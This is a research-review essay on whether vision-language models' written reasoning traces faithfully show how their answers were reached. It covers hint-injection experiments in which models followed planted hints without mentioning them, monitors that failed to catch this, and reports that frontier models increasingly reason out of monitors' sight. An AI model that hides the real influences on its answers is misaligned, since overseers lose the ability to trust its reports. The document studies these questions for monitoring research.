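If the steps produce the answer, the answer should change as they accumulate. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 open models: 12 ordinary instruction-following models and six trained or set to reason at length. They cut each reasoning trace off after every step, added the word "Answer:", and recorded the probability of each option letter. The point of commitment is the earliest step after which the model's preferred option no longer changes. A value of 0 means the model already favoured its final answer before writing anything.

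The table gives the results for four models that could write as many steps as they liked.

| Model | Mean step of commitment, correct answers | Median, correct answers | Mean, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 1.30 | 0 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 4.78 | 6 | 2.90 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.94 | 0 | 1.42 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, thinking mode | 2.00 | 0 | 2.31 |

The median shows that Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct had its final choice before the first step for at least half of its correct answers. The Thinking version took 4.8 steps, but it also writes longer traces, so this may be a small part of the whole. The Thinking version settled sooner on its wrong answers than on its right ones, which suggests that many of its errors begin as an early wrong choice that later steps don't correct.

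Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also compared each model's choice before any reasoning with its final answer. They used 436 multiple-choice questions from MathVerse, including the text-dominant and vision-only versions. Their summary measure is

net gain = share of initially wrong answers that the reasoning corrects − share of initially right answers that it spoils.

The net gains below follow from their counts.

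| Model and version of the questions | Right before any steps | Right at the end | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, text-dominant | 272 | 338 | 96 | 30 | 0.48 |
| Instruct, vision-only | 153 | 252 | 146 | 47 | 0.21 |
| Thinking, text-dominant | 127 | 307 | 185 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Thinking, vision-only | 108 | 254 | 162 | 16 | 0.35 |

These results support written reasoning much more than the commitment figures do. On the text-dominant questions, the Thinking model got 307 answers right, and 185 of those (60%) had been wrong before it wrote any steps. The steps probably contributed to those 185 answers. For the Instruct model, 96 of 338 correct answers (28%) had initially been wrong. Both models gained less when they had to read everything from the picture.

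The Thinking model's first choices were right only 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The Instruct model got 62% on the same questions, so many of them can be answered without written steps. The Thinking model probably does badly when forced to answer immediately because it was trained to reason at length, and this exaggerates how much its steps contribute.

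Early commitment does not prove that a trace is unfaithful. A person may see at a glance that two bars differ by 12 and then write out the readings that made it obvious. The measure records when the preferred option stops changing, but it does not show whether the reasons written afterwards are the ones that led to the answer. It also does not capture growing confidence, since an option that goes from 40% to 99% counts as settled from the start if it was ahead throughout.

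A late change of answer also does not show that the written steps led to the new answer. In one vision-only problem about a pentagon inscribed in a circle, InternVL3-38B first favoured a wrong option and later switched to the correct one, 100°. But its written steps ended with an angle of 130°, which was not among the options.

More reasoning steps can also lower accuracy. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) stopped three reasoning models partway through their reasoning, at points such as commas and full stops, and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, but on MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, it ended more than 2% below its peak.

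GPT-5 classified just over half of the errors by one of the models, Vision-R1, as misreadings of the image. Tian and colleagues report that most of these misreadings disappeared if the model answered sooner. This count is generous because it includes every case where the answer was right at any earlier stopping point, and a model that switched between options would sometimes be right at one of those points by chance.

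Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to "visual forgetting", because the model's attention to the image dropped as the trace grew. Showing the model the image again at intervals raised accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. A trace can therefore influence the answer and make it worse.

### Changing the question or the image

A trace may also leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by deliberately introducing an influence and checking whether it appears in the trace.

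Sánchez Villegas and colleagues added misleading hints to the vision-only questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated option B. They tested four models on questions that each model usually got right without a hint, sampling ten responses with the hint and ten without. They measured the hint's effect as the difference in how often the model chose the hinted option. Most kinds of hint had an effect. The exception was a line of debugging output that only implied the answer, which had little effect as text but influenced most of the models when it appeared inside the image.

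They then had another model read the traces under two sets of instructions. In one, they told this monitor that there might have been a hint and asked whether it had influenced the reasoning. In the other, they didn't mention hints and asked whether the model that wrote the traces had relied mainly on the image or on text.

Neither monitor was reliable. In one geometry problem, a hint gave the answer as 90°. Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated 55°, wrote that this was not an option, and chose 90°. The first monitor detected no influence from the hint, because the hint does not appear in the trace. The second detected that the reasoning didn't support the answer.

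The two models trained to reason showed the reverse pattern. They mentioned the hints more often, so a monitor that had been told about hints could find them. In one trace, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking derived a length of 2√3, which was one of the options, and then decided it must have made a mistake because the professor had said 6. But a monitor that had not been told about hints often accepted these long, fluent traces as genuine reasoning from the image. In practice, nobody tells a grader which hidden influence to look for, and the experiment covers only influences that the researchers thought to plant.

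Changing the image tests whether a trace mentions the visual evidence that affected the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove one object at a time, such as a backpack, from about 3,400 pictures, producing about 5,300 pairs of original and edited images. Eight open models answered the same question about each image in a pair. The paper measures the shift in a model's answers as half the sum of the absolute changes in the options' probabilities, so a move from 70% and 30% to 40% and 60% counts as 0.3. Faithful traces should mention the removed object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

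Larger shifts were weakly correlated with mentions of the object. When the models reasoned before answering, the correlation averaged 0.200 on one dataset and 0.129 on the other. When they answered first and explained afterwards, it averaged 0.303 and 0.264. All eight models showed this difference on both datasets. This is surprising because reasoning can influence the answer only if it is written first.

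The editing may be partly responsible. As a control, the editor redrew 500 images without removing anything, and Qwen3.5-9B answered questions about them. When the model reasoned first, the average shift was 0.079 for the redrawn images and 0.138 for those with an object removed, so more than half of the shift could come from the redrawing and ordinary variation in the reasoning. When it answered first, the average shifts were 0.035 and 0.096. Such noise weakens a correlation, and it made up a larger share of the shift when reasoning came first.

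A simpler score in the same study counts a failure only if the top answer changes and the explanation omits the object. Its averages were high, between 0.895 and 0.951, but the top answer rarely changed, so there were few chances to fail. Both scores also treat any mention of the object as a reason for the answer, although a model that lists everything in the picture will mention the backpack whether or not it mattered.

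### Tracing influence inside the model

Token attribution looks inside a vision-language model to score how much its output relied on each input token, which is a piece of text or a small patch of the image. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VTRACE, a method that follows this influence both directly to the answer and through the reasoning.

VTRACE first estimates from the model's attention layers how much each token contributes to each later one. Call this table of direct contributions *W*. An image patch can also act indirectly, by contributing to a word in the trace that then contributes to the answer. Multiplying *W* by itself gives the influence along all paths with one intermediate token, a third factor covers two intermediate tokens, and so on. The total is

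*R* = γ*W* + γ²*W*² + γ³*W*³ + …,

where γ sets the weight of longer paths. A final step adjusts the balance between image and text according to how much less likely the response becomes when either is masked.

In one picture of a police officer, the officer's cap was important to the answer. The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches by direct contribution, 51st by the strongest path alone, and 2nd by the sum of all paths. Much of its influence passed through words in the trace such as "badge".

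Yuan and colleagues tested the scores on Qwen3-VL-8B's responses to questions from six benchmarks, including MathVista, MMMU and MathVerse. They removed the highest-ranked tokens first and measured how quickly the original response became less likely, then restored the tokens in the same order and measured how quickly its likelihood recovered. Compared with the best earlier method, VTRACE improved the recovery score by 7.1% and lowered the removal score, where lower is better, by 18.0%. Ignoring indirect paths reduced the recovery score from 0.610 to 0.470, so the words of the trace seem to carry information from the image.

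This is some of the best evidence that traces do more than accompany the answer, but it doesn't settle whether a given trace produced its answer. The main test measures the likelihood of the whole response, of which the final answer is usually a tiny part. The original trace also stays in the model's context while the researchers remove parts of the input, so the model could copy the answer from the trace's last line.

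Attribution also doesn't establish whether the reasoning is sound. It can show that the model relied on the patch with the highest bar, but not whether it read the bar as 34 or 36. VTRACE scored about as well on wrong answers as on right ones.

### Frontier models and hidden reasoning

The experiments above mostly use open models with up to 38 billion parameters. Newer and larger models may depend less on what they write. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

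*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that in this work GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These problems are far harder than subtracting one bar's value from another's, so a current model could probably find the answer to many benchmark items before writing any steps. The result doesn't show whether a model does this when asked to reason.

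The ability to reason without writing out steps may depend mainly on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If so, it will probably keep growing as base models improve, whatever developers do later to encourage written steps.

In practice, graders also often lack access to a model's full reasoning. By the second half of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were generally giving users only summaries of their newest models' reasoning. A summary cannot be graded as a trace because it may omit a misread bar or present three attempts at a step as one clean step. Step precision would then measure the quality of the summary. Graders can assess an explanation in the model's reply, but the model writes that text separately, after the hidden reasoning. Developers can examine the full reasoning, so step-level results for these models depend on what the developers publish or whom they give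 access to.

### What a sound trace is still good for

Sometimes users need the explanation as well as the answer. A mathematician can check every line of a proof, and a valid proof remains valid even if the model guessed the theorem first. A radiologist can compare the image findings given for a diagnosis with the scan. In these cases an unsound explanation is a defect even when the answer is right, regardless of how the model reached it.

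This reply applies only when someone will use the explanation. If a system reports only a label, a benchmark's traces matter only as evidence of how the model will behave on the next image. A sound trace is weak evidence of that if the model would have given the same answer without it. After all, the models in *Mirage* wrote confident descriptions of images they had never received.

Another reply is that some problems cannot be solved without written steps. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, so a long enough calculation has to store its intermediate results somewhere, most obviously in the trace. On such problems, the answer must depend on the written steps. Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking also corrected 185 answers while reasoning, which supports the same conclusion.

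How far this applies depends on the model and the problem. It applies well to long derivations but poorly to simple questions about a picture, where Zhao and colleagues could suppress the reasoning with little loss in performance. The jump from 6 minutes to 40 means that fewer problems now require written steps. Even when a problem requires them, the trace can include steps that did not contribute to the answer, and it can misdescribe how the model interpreted the image.

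Separate questions about each fact, like those in MMEvalPro and MATHLENS, don't rely on the model's written reasoning, so they work equally well when the developer hides it or the model writes none. But they don't show whether the model used those facts in the full problem. Paired images that differ in one detail, like those of Ye and colleagues, come closer to testing that.
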